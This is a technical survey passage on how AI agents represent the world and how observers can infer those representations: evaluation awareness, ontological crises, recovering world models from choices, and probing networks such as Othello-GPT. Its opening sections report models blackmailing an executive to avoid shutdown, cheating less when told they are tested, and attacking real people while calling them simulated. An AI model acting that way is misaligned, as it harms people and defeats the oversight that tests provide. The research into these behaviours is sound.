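Unlike AIXI, a language model has been trained on a lot of text about systems like itself, including how developers test them. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) compared how a model acted when it took a situation to be real with how it acted when it took the situation to be a test. The model played an email agent called Alex at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut Alex down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to stop the replacement.

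They then added a notice that the model was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first consider which. In 500 runs of this version, Claude Opus 4 said the situation was real in 21.4%, said it was an evaluation in 64.8%, and took no position in the other 13.8%. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. These rates are for a 2025 model, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour.

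The gap is large, but the researchers did not assign the belief, so they observed P(blackmail | states "real"), which need not equal P(blackmail | do(believes "real")). All 500 runs started from the same prompt and differed only in the words the model happened to generate. Early reasoning focused on the executive's threat could have made both the statement and the blackmail more likely. The model might also have already been leaning towards blackmail and generated a statement that fit that plan. And the statement may not match what the model believes, as Anthropic acknowledges. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used simple probes to separate test prompts from real-use prompts by the activations they produced in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A model's activations can therefore carry information about the difference even if its output doesn't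 mention it.

The researchers did control which runs included the notice asking the model to consider whether it was being tested, and the notice apparently prevented much of the blackmail. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96% of runs when it had a goal that conflicted with the company's, and in 86% when it did not. With it, the rate was at most 30%, even if every run in which the model took no position on whether it was being tested ended in blackmail. This fits the researchers' suggestion that models assume a situation is real unless something prompts them to ask.

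A security incident in July 2026 gives some evidence that an agent's plan can shape the beliefs it states. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, and described them as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the test. With about four, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But its actions did not change, and with all sixteen it continued the attack in every run they observed.

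Adding a section that told the model not to attack had more effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the target was real, every clearly invalid argument they found in the answers supported the view that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning". They also think safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Five other models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the target was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

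An experimenter can tell a model that it is in a test instead of relying on the model's reports of what it believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from a single task and peralice chose this line because an earlier experiment suggested it would be the most revealing change to the prompt. The line may also have hinted at what the testers wanted. Fable 5.1 might have ignored the line, or believed it and behaved the same.

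A model's behaviour also varies with the kind of test it thinks it is in. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined runs in which Gemini clearly reasoned that its situation was artificial. It acted unethically less often than its average when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing along with a simulation. In one task, the model had 15 guesses to find a number from 1 to 1,024, and the feedback on wrong guesses was false 30% of the time. It could also open the file containing the answer, although the instructions told it not to cheat. An agent that takes the task for a hacking puzzle would see opening the file as the clever solution, while one that takes it for a test of honesty would see it as something to avoid. The team found an association but had no direct evidence that the beliefs caused the behaviour.

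In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic reported signs that the model's suspicion of being tested affected a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gave little indication of whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

### When a goal no longer fits the world model

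If an agent decides that the people it deals with are simulated, its goals about people may no longer apply to them. A bigger change in its world model can leave a goal with nothing to refer to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. Its *ontology*, meaning the kinds of things and properties its world model can represent, has changed, but its goal is still written in the old one. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

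One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of percepts, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal only stands in for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

de Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. The agent has an old model and a new one, each with a finite number of states, and a utility function U that gives a value to every old state. The method looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average of U over the old states it maps to. In principle, programmers could do this in advance for every model they expect the agent to consider.

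To find φ, the method also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Write T₀ˣ for the old model's transition probabilities when the agent takes action x, A₀ for its probabilities of what the agent will observe in each state, and T₁ˣ and A₁ for the same things in the new model. A good pair of maps should satisfy

φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀φ ≈ A₁,

and the same with the models swapped. Reading from right to left, the first condition means translating a new state into the old model, predicting there what x will do, and translating the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The method adds up the mismatches using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two probability distributions agree, and searches for the maps with the smallest total.

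de Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map that de Blanc's program found. The third column gives the translated values for the agent's goal, and the last column shows what the same map does to a different goal, standing in the old third cell.

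| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The other goal is less clear, because the old third cell was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and no cell in the new corridor is both. The map sends the agent to the fourth cell. If someone wanted the agent in the third cell because a charger stood two steps from the left end, it will stop one cell too far to the right. The correct cell depends on why someone wanted the agent there, which can't be determined from the structure of the two models.

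Another limitation of the method is that it always gives the same value to new states that map to the same old state. Suppose the robot in the four-room building discovers that the store is actually two small rooms, only one of which has the charger. If both map to "store", the translated goal assigns them the same value. The old goal contains no preference between the two rooms because the old model represented them as one room. People who translate a machine's concepts into human ones can run into the same problem.

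de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck on several inferior maps, and the published one is the best of ten attempts. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, that both models divide time into the same steps, and that neither has continuous quantities such as temperature.

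## Inferring a world model from an agent's choices

A single choice reveals little about an agent's world model, but an outsider who can set the agent's goals can present it with a long series of choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if the agent is good enough at reaching those goals, its choices determine its environment's transition function to within a known error.

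### Questions in the form of bets

The method is like offering someone bets on a coin to find out what they believe about it. When the robot in the four-room building drives east from the kitchen, its wheels slip one time in ten, so it reaches the hall with probability 0.9. Suppose an outsider who doesn't know this number tells the robot to drive east from the kitchen ten times, returning after each success, and offers it two ways to win. If the robot first drives south, it wins by reaching the hall more than k times. If it first drives north, it wins by reaching the hall k times or fewer. The kitchen has walls to the north and south, so the first move only declares the robot's bet.

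| k | Chance of winning after opening north (k or fewer) | Chance of winning after opening south (more than k) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A capable robot moves south first when k is 8 and north first when k is 9. It switches at the median number of successes, so the outsider estimates the probability of success as 9/10. If the wheels slipped half the time, the robot would switch at k = 5. The outsider needs to see only the first move and can then stop the robot. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function.

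The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so the robot can always return to the kitchen for another try. The agent has no deadline, and it must always take the same action when given the same history and goal. A goal can specify what should happen now, next or eventually, put several such steps in order, and join alternatives with "or". A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. A goal with ten tries has depth 21, with one step for the opening move and two for each try.

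The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its *failure rate*. It doesn't matter how engineers built or trained the agent.

### How much the choices reveal

An imperfect agent may take the worse bet when the two are nearly equal, so its switch can miss the median. Richens and colleagues limit the size of the miss with a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance that a random quantity lands far from its average. With N tries, the error in the estimate is at most √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))), where P is the true transition probability. A goal of depth n has room for (n − 1)/2 tries, so if P̂ is the estimate,

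|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101, which allows 50 tries, the error is at most about 0.075 if P = 0.5 and about 0.015 if P = 0.01. The second bound is larger than P itself. An event with probability 0.01 has about a 61% chance of never happening in 50 tries, so the best bet for every k is the same as if the event were impossible. An agent that has never learned of the event can therefore make the same choices as one that knows its exact probability, which matters if the event is the robot falling down a stairwell. The agent would have to be just as reliable on goals of depth 881 to bring the bound down to half of P when P = 0.01.

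Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, but does so up to depth 901, gives the same bound as the agent above. Over hundreds of tries, the number of successes stays close to its average, so the wrong bet usually has so little chance of winning that an agent that took it would not reach even a tenth of the best agent's success rate.

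If an agent pursues only immediate goals, the outsider can learn nothing about these probabilities from its choices, even if the agent pursues those goals perfectly. Suppose the outsider asks the robot to be in the hall after one move, and it drives east. That is the right choice whether driving east works nine times in ten or one time in a hundred, as long as no other move works better. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent are compatible with every value of P from 0 to 1, so the agent doesn't need to learn a world model.

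A simplified version of the procedure was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked fairly well. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. For the least experienced agents, using goals up to depth 600 reduced the error only to 0.155, presumably because those agents had learned the wrong probabilities.

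This test was easy in one respect, because each agent had an explicit world model and planned with it, though the procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent is known to have, but the claim that every sufficiently capable agent has one depends on the proof.

### Agents that act at random or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. If an agent chooses partly at random, the outsider looks for the k at which the agent starts to favour the other bet. This works only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a fair coin for every opening move. It would always have at least half the best agent's chance of winning, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound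 is also looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.075 with P = 0.5, 50 tries and a failure rate of 0.1.

The result for partial observation applies even to a robot that has no camera and can't tell when it is in the kitchen. If it moves at random for long enough, it will eventually drive east from the kitchen ten times, with the same odds of reaching the hall as before. It still has to know how often driving east works to pick the better bet at the start. Cifuentes remarks that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

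This depends on the goals being about the real rooms. If they were about what the robot observes, and every room looked the same, the robot could be a perfect agent without knowing any transition probabilities. The lack of a deadline matters too. If slower successes counted for less, moving at random might no longer be the best plan, and Cifuentes notes that the theorem might then be false.

Cifuentes also proved that simpler bets, similar to those in Richens and colleagues' experiment, are enough. For example, the outsider can ask whether the robot would rather bet on reaching the hall 21 times in a row or on slipping on a single try, and then ask the same question with 22 times in a row. The robot's chance of 21 successes in a row is 0.9²¹, or about 0.109, which is higher than the 0.1 chance of a slip. Its chance of 22 in a row is about 0.098, which is lower. If the robot picks the better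 bet both times, the outsider can tell from those two choices alone that its chance of reaching the hall on each try is between 0.897 and 0.901.

Reaching many goals in one environment takes less knowledge than coping when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with one that Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024. The earlier theorem says that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model. Suppose an agent can speed up or slow down the machine with the warning light but can't touch the light. The transition function can be the same whether the heat causes the light or the light causes the heat, so the agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is true. If someone else disconnected the light, the agent would need to know which one causes the other.

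### Whether the agent uses the model

A policy can contain information that the agent never uses as a model. Suppose engineers worked out the correct opening move for each bet and stored the answers in a table. The robot would pass the test by looking up its moves, without calculating how often the wheels slip. The proof needs only a limited set of bets, so the table could be quite small. Richens and colleagues accept this point and claim to show that a world model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use".

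The table becomes less plausible as the range of goals grows. The number of possible goals of depth n rises doubly exponentially with n, so no table could cover all of them for long tasks. To handle them, an agent of reasonable size would have to calculate its answers from something more compact. A stored transition function is an obvious candidate, but the theorem doesn't prove that the agent has one in that form.

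If a world model is anything that carries information about how the environment changes, the robot with the table has one. Li and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they saw little use in calling a lookup table a model of tic-tac-toe. Either way, an outsider can use the recovered probabilities to predict the environment. But the outsider can't assume that correcting one probability inside the robot would change all its related choices, because the robot with the table has no such probability to correct.

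The theorem is still stronger than a famous one from 1970, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the older theorem shows only that a good regulator acts deterministically, so even a device that does the same thing in every state would count as a model of its environment.

They also present their theorem as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who argued that robots could sense the world directly instead of modelling it. The bets are hard for such a robot because it has to commit before the first try. It can sense that it is in the kitchen, but not how often its wheels will slip over the next ten drives. A robot that learns by trying might do well at many practical tasks and still choose the wrong first action. The theorem therefore rules out general competence without practice for an agent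 that has learned nothing about how its environment works. It does not settle how well an agent could do by learning as it goes.

### Two models behind the same behaviour

An outsider who knows the transition function may still be unable to predict what an agent will do when something in its environment changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The patient's blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if not, and the system tries to maximise the average of Y. Patients belong to five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is.

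Suppose a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at Z = 1. The table compares two causal models that the system might have learned. Each pair of numbers gives Y under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual result, both models | Z fixed at 1, model A | Z fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
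| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the second drug, the expected utilities are 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.6 for treatment 1 under both models. The system therefore prescribes treatment 1 either way, and watching it for longer won't show which model it has. With the second drug, a system with model A still prescribes treatment 1, which has an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for treatment 0. A system with model B switches to treatment 0, which has an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for treatment 1.

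The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5. Blood pressure in these patients is normally 0, so neither the system nor anyone watching it has seen how they respond to the treatments when their blood pressure is 1. Offering the system bets about its ordinary patients would not show which model it uses either, because the models assign the same probabilities to everything that happens to those patients.

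Bellot and colleagues call an agent *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions there match the real effects. Assuming this is plausible for an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment, and it lets an observer set limits on what the agent might prefer elsewhere. Here, types 1 and 4 already have Z = 1, and they contribute 0.4 to the average for treatment 1 and 0.2 to the average for treatment 0. The other three types could add anything from 0 to 0.6 to either average, so the average is between 0.4 and 1.0 for treatment 1 and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. In the agent's model, the advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't tell which treatment the agent would prefer.

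An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. In the example, treatment 1 works for all ordinary patients with Z = 1, and treatment 0 works for half of them. If those success rates held with the second drug, the medical system would be predictable if more than two-thirds of its ordinary patients had Z = 1. At 70%, treatment 1 would average at least 0.70 and treatment 0 at most 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65, so the system would choose treatment 1 whatever it believed about the other patients.

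### What extra assumptions buy

The observer can narrow the limits by watching the agent in a second environment where it is also grounded, such as a clinic that has already fixed some of the relevant variables by experiment. Knowing part of the causal structure also helps. If some measured variable accounts for everything that blood pressure and the outcome have in common, and the agent knows this too, ordinary patients provide more information about what the second drug would do.

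Weaker assumptions widen the limits. For each treatment, the table gives the lower limit on its advantage over the other in patients with Z = 1, as the agent sees it. An observer can be sure the agent prefers a treatment only if that treatment's lower limit is above zero.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1's advantage is at least | Treatment 0's advantage is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is grounded and the second drug fixes Z at 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
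| The same, but the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the agent has its own measure of success, which agrees at least 90% of the time when Y = 1 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The agent is grounded, and 90% of new patients have Z = 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The agent is grounded, and something about blood pressure has changed in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

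The last row holds for any agent and any amount of data. If an agent learns that something has changed but the observer knows nothing about how it changed, the agent's past behaviour rules out nothing. An agent that only roughly maximises its expected utility is also harder to predict. The observer can predict its choice between two decisions only if one has a higher expected utility by some margin, because the agent might not notice a smaller difference.

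This method cannot reveal some beliefs even when the environment stays the same. Under one common definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that a grounded agent's behaviour can never show that it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair. Behaviour can reveal more about an agent's beliefs about harm. An observer who knows the success rates of 40% and 60% can conclude that the medical system believes treatment 1 harms at most 40% of patients, where harm means that treatment 0 would have helped them and treatment 1 does not.

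### Separating beliefs from goals

Inferring an agent's world model is much easier for someone who set its goals, or at least knows what it is trying to maximise. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning works out a policy from an environment and a goal, *inverse reinforcement learning* works out the goal from an environment and a policy, and their own procedure works out the environment from a policy and a goal. Someone who comes across an unfamiliar agent has only the policy, or a sample of it, and has to work out the goal and the world model together. Philosophers face a similar problem in radical interpretation, where they try to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings at the same time.

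*Bayesian inverse planning*, which the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed, treats this as a matter of probability:

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, beliefs) × P(goal, beliefs).

To find the first factor on the right, the observer works out what an agent with that goal and those beliefs would plan to do, and allows for the agent making some mistakes. The second factor is how plausible that combination of goal and beliefs was before the observer saw the agent's choices.

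Suppose the robot drives from the kitchen to the hall, then to the office, and stays there. At each step it can drive in one of four directions or stay put. Assume it takes the option its plan recommends with probability 0.9 and each of the other four with probability 0.025. The observer considers three explanations.

| Explanation | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the charger and knows the charger is in the store | 0.70 | 0.06 |
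| It wants the charger and believes the charger is in the office | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| It wants to be in the office | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The robot's stop in the office nearly rules out the explanation in which its map is accurate. But a robot with a mistaken map and a robot that wants to be in the office would make the same moves, so the odds between these two explanations stay at two to one, however many times the robot repeats the trip. Giving the robot the charger's true location could separate them, because a robot that wants the charger will then go on to the store, while one that wants to be in the office will stay.

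Someone has to write the planner and the allowance for mistakes into this method by hand. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn them instead in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). Their network watched simple agents collect coloured objects in mazes of 11 by 11 squares. It summarised an agent's past episodes and current episode separately, then predicted what the agent would do next. In one experiment, some agents were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. After training on 120 agents, the network could tell these kinds apart among 120 new ones. It also split the agents without memory into two groups the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored mazes clockwise and one that explored them anticlockwise.

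To test for false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues sometimes made the objects swap places when an agent reached an intermediate goal. If the swap happened out of its sight, the agent made its next move as if nothing had changed. The observing network could see the whole maze, so it had to consider what the agent had seen to predict that move. The researchers reported that it did, and that it passed a version of a test psychologists give to children, in which someone moves an object while another person isn't looking. They could also train it to predict the agents' beliefs directly.

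The network still depended on assumptions about how agents turn goals and beliefs into actions, but it learned them from the agents it trained on. In the simplest experiment, with agents that moved at random, it predicted new agents best when they came from the same population as the training agents. This is a weakness if the agent being studied is unlike any earlier one.

### How far behaviour can settle what an agent wants

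Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that more data alone would not solve the problem. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that makes the agent more or less rational, including any errors in its world model. Even an observer who knows the whole policy π knows only that p(R) = π. For any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. Three of these pairs of planner and reward function are especially simple.

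- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The agent wants to do exactly what π prescribes in each state, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent hates doing what π prescribes, and its planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

A sensible explanation of an agent's choices also has an opposite that fits them equally well. If a robot wants the charger and plans well, an observer can also describe it as wanting to avoid the charger and planning as badly as possible, because reversing both the goal and the planning leaves the policy unchanged.

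Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning had found milder kinds of ambiguity. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither what an agent should do nor what it prefers. Watching a *perfectly rational* agent in enough different environments removes most of the remaining ambiguity. No amount of watching removes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because an irrational planner can differ from a rational one in any way. A wrong guess could have serious consequences. Whatever a machine does on someone's behalf, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

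Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, where they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair of planner and reward has to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. A few extra lines turn a program for π into any of the three solutions above, so those solutions are nearly as simple as a pair can be. The mirror image of the sensible explanation is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three trivial ones, because it has to specify which of an agent's habits are mistakes and which are preferences, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

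The informal step is open to challenge, because the sensible explanation might itself be the shortest way to produce the policy. For the robot, a program containing a map, a goal and a route planner could be much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation. The shortest program for π would then already contain the sensible explanation, and the trivial explanations would be slightly longer because they add something to that program. The same argument would also seem to show that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, a conclusion few physicists would accept, since someone could describe the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens.

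This reply works better for engineered agents than for people, because nobody knows whether the shortest program for a person's behaviour would divide into a goal and a planner. It also doesn't fully rule out the mirror image, which is longer by only a couple of minus signs, a difference so small that the choice of programming language can reverse it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need what they call *normative assumptions*, such as that an agent isn't trying to fail. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

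Richens and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem by defining success in terms of goals the outsider has set, so the outsider need not assume anything about what the agent really wants. The outsider can then recover what a competent agent must have learned about its environment. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can also recover an agent's *mistaken* world model, but only if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. An agent that knew how often its wheels slipped but deliberately chose the bets it expected to lose would appear to have a mistaken world model.

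## Reading a world model from a network's activations

A robot's activations may contain an accurate estimate of how often its wheels slip, even if the robot deliberately loses its bets. A researcher who can record the activations can look for that estimate with a probe.

### How to make a probe

To check whether a language model steering the four-room robot tracks the current room, a researcher can take four steps.

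1. Run the model on 10,000 transcripts of the robot's trips, and record the activation vector h at one layer at the end of each transcript.
2. Label each vector with the room the robot was in at that moment.
3. Fit a classifier to 8,000 of the labelled vectors.
4. Test the classifier on the other 2,000.

With more than two possible answers, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b),

where W has a row of weights for each room and b has a constant for each room. Wh + b gives every room a score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 3 for the kitchen, 1 for the hall and 0 for the other two rooms become 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Fitting adjusts W and b until the correct rooms get high probabilities, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The test on new transcripts matters because h may contain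 thousands of numbers, so the probe has many chances to fit coincidences. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer to see where the information appears.

### Why a high score can mislead

A probe may work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. If the activations held only a list of the robot's moves, a powerful enough probe could work out the room from the list, even though the model never had. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang also proposed *control tasks*, in which the probe has to learn randomly assigned labels for words. A probe that learns random labels as easily as real ones is powerful enough to find its own answers, so its success is weak evidence about the network.

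The input may also give the answer away. If each transcript ends with "you are now in the hall", any vector that preserves the text will reveal the room. One check is to probe an untrained network, which has random weights and so has learned nothing, but still passes on some information about its input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring how well simple features of the input predict the answer (the floor) and how well the whole input could predict it (the ceiling). A probe's adjusted score is then

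(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg compared probes from a 2024 study, which read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations, with a classifier that saw only short strings of words from the conversations. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, and the classifier was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the probes' accuracy whether the model represents its users.

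Even if the network did compute the information, it may not use it, so researchers follow probes with activation edits. A low probe score can also mislead, as it did for a network trained on a board game.

### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

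Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on such lists. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in its input described the board or the rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 110,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

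They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

| | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probe, a network with one hidden layer, did far better, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

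To test whether the network used this information, they chose a disc and changed its colour in the activations. They measured how far the probe's reading was from the desired board, then moved the activation vector x a small step in the direction that reduced this error L:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

They repeated the step until the probe's output matched the new board. They edited every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers still had information about the old board and could undo a change made to only one layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board. Over 1,000 cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, so it could hardly have memorised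 the right moves.

### "Mine" and "yours"

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board, rather than reading it from the activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled this by labeling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. A linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate with the new labels, compared with 75.0% for the black and white labels.

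The labels matter because converting "mine" and "yours" into colours takes multiplication. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only calculate weighted sums, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. A nonlinear probe can calculate the product, so the worry about nonlinear probes was partly justified. The network had worked out the board, but the probe was converting it into colours.

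With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a direction to its activations. Adding the "mine" direction for a square turned an opponent's disc into the player's own, and the predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

Garg later checked how much of the probes' accuracy could be matched using the input alone. Knowing who placed each disc, but ignoring every change of colour, is enough to identify black, white and empty squares with 80% accuracy. The linear probe for black and white scored 74% in this check, so its score is not evidence that the network represents anything beyond where the discs were placed. The probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, against a baseline of 81%.

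The rules for a legal move in Othello are the same for both players if discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", though someone looking at the board would more naturally label them black and white. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The right categories aren't always clear even in hindsight. Gravity depends on the square of the distance between two objects, and a network that predicts gravity might store the squared distance. A researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square. Someone who probes for the wrong one might conclude that the network doesn't have the information.

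### How complete the board is

The result has held up in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" worked even in a network with one layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model trained on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence for an internal board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found that the directions for different squares and colours share structure, so the network does not represent the board as 64 unrelated facts.

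There is less agreement on how much the network relies on its representation of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network updates this representation first and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had found that from about the thirtieth move, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the representation still changed the predicted moves at this stage, which suggests that the network uses both the board and simpler rules.

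*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) shows that accurate move predictions don't guarantee an accurate board. The researchers took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to output the whole board. It often got only "enough of" the board right to determine the legal moves. Two boards with the same legal next moves require the same prediction, so training on moves does less to make the network distinguish them. This network had learned from one million games instead of 20 million, so the result doesn't contradict the accurate probes of the original.

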